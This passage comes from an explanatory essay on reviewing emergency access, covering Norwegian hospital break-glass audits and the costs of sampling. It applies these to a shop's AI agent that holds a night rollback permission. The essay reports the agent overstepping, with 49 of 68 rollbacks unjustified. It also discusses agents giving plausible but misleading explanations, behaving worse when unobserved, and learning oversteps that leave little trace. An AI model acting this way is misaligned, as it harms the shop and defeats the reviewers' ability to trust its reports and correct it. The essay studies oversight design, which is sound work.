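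A later study distinguished real emergencies from other exceptions. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian thesis on access to patient records, reports Rostad's figures for eight hospitals over one month. Staff used a general exception 54,096 times (17% of accesses) and emergency access only 67 times (0.07%). These percentages imply totals of about 318,000 and 96,000 accesses, so they can't have the same base. But the counts still show that staff used the general exception routinely and rarely used emergency access.

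Frequent use of an exception doesn't prove misuse. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, exceptions accounted for about 15% of opened documents. The general exception was for legitimate work that the access rules had not anticipated, such as when a patient moved between departments. A third of the staff who used exceptions most did not consciously choose the reason they recorded, but Rostad and Edsberg found the informative reasons useful for working out how to meet the same needs without exceptions. If the shop's agent keeps using its night permission for the same harmless job, management should likewise permit that job directly.

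Distinguishing the two kinds of exception also makes review possible. The Norwegian guidance *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires staff to document why they used emergency access and the organisation to follow up every use as a departure from normal procedure. At three minutes each, reviewing a month's 67 emergency uses would take less than three and a half hours. Reviewing the 54,096 general ones would take about 2,700 hours, or a month's work for 18 people.

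*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) proposes using software to look for an explanation for each access, so that people review only the accesses it can't explain. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that such explanations could cover over 94% of accesses. The University of Michigan's health system logged over 4 million records in one week, so even at 94%, about 240,000 would remain for review. An explained access can also be improper, since a doctor who has an appointment with a patient may read parts of the record out of curiosity.

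A pilot at two Oslo hospitals searched 7.3 million accesses for unusual patterns, gave 150 a particularly high score and passed 29 to managers for further action. That is a manageable number, but nobody knows how many improper accesses scored low. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) note in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* that little research has examined whether hospitals' audit rules find inappropriate behaviour. IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, considers log checks ineffective unless reviewers have guidance on what counts as unauthorised access.

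### When later review is enough

Later review can correct an action only if somebody can still undo the harm. The shop can republish a release it should have kept, but a hospital can't make a clerk forget a neighbour's diagnosis. Reviewing an action is worth the cost, for correction alone, when

$$q \times d \times r > c,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the action was wrong, $d$ the chance that the reviewer recognises this, $r$ the harm that can still be reversed and $c$ the cost of the review. In the earlier example, 49 of the agent's 68 rollbacks were unjustified, which makes $q$ 72%. If reviewers recognise 80% of these and save $300 each time by republishing the release, a review saves $173 on average. At $20 each, the shop should review every rollback. If only one in 1,000 routine file edits is wrong, a review of an edit saves 24 cents, so checking edits isn't worthwhile for this purpose.

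A random sample can still reveal a repeated error. If 49 rollbacks were unjustified, reviewing 6% of all rollbacks gives a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only two deletions were wrong, the shop would have to review 78% of deletions for the same chance. If reviewers also recognise only half the mistakes they see, the shop would have to review 12% of rollbacks for a 95% chance of finding a mistake, but even reviewing every deletion would give only a 75% chance. Sampling therefore suits frequent, minor errors, but the shop should review every use of a dangerous permission that is rarely used.

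The reviewer also needs a complete record, including what the pager and error log showed when the agent acted. The shop's software should write this record, because an agent that misread its permission will probably also misdescribe it. An agent's explanation is less useful than it looks, because a language model can produce a detailed and plausible reason for every action. When hospital staff under pressure leave uninformative reasons, the reviewer at least has a warning. The record should also cover nights when the agent could have acted but did not, so that reviewers can see the emergencies it missed.

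Expiry can limit harm that a later review could not undo. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) combines expiry with review by giving a doctor a digital token for an emergency override. The token covers only the records relevant to the suspected emergency, expires after a set time and leaves an entry for auditors.

### Deterring people and changing agents

Review can also deter some misuse. A person who weighs the consequences will hold back if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds her gain. Suppose a clerk would pay $50 to read a neighbour's record. If the hospital reviews 1% of accesses and recognises half of the improper ones, the penalty has to exceed $10,000 to deter her, and losing her job would probably cost her more than that. If it reviews only 0.05%, the penalty has to exceed $200,000.

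Real people don't know these odds, and logging can deter them from doing their jobs. Hystad cites a survey in which 5.1% of respondents said logging had led them at least once to avoid information they should have read. In another survey, 14.7% agreed at least partly that logging had stopped them from reading something they should have read for their work. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that stricter review can also harm patients.

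An AI agent doesn't learn from a reprimand the way a person does. Unless the software saves the reviewer's finding and shows it to the agent later, the next run starts without it. The agent's behaviour changes only if the developer retrains the model or the shop changes the agent's instructions, tools or permissions. Telling the agent that someone will review its work might make it more careful, but it would be responding to the instruction, not to having been caught before. It might also behave worse when it believes nobody will check. The shop could test the warning's effect by running the agent through the same outages with and without it.

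Sampling also works differently when nothing deters the agent between reviews. If reviewers check a share $s$ of actions and recognise a share $d$ of the mistakes, the expected number of wrong actions up to the first discovery is

$$\frac{1}{s\,d}.$$

If the shop reviews a random 10% of actions and reviewers recognize 80% of the wrong ones they see, it should expect 12.5 wrong actions by the time it notices a problem. Needless rollbacks at $500 each would cost $6,250. Wrong deletions at $20,000 each would cost $250,000, so the shop shouldn't rely on later review for deletions. Reviewing every rollback reduces the expected number of needless ones to 1.25, plus any that occur while a review is pending.

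Tightening a permission immediately affects every copy of the agent that uses it, which is an advantage over disciplining an employee. Retraining takes longer, usually requires the shop to rely on the developer, and can have side effects. Training that penalises only the oversteps reviewers find could favour oversteps that leave little trace, and an agent penalised for every doubtful rollback could stop acting in real emergencies.

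If management tightens the permission after a single bad night, the agent will need stronger evidence to act, so it will also miss more real emergencies. Management should therefore look at the reviews of several nights in a row, including nights when the agent did nothing, before deciding how much authority to remove.
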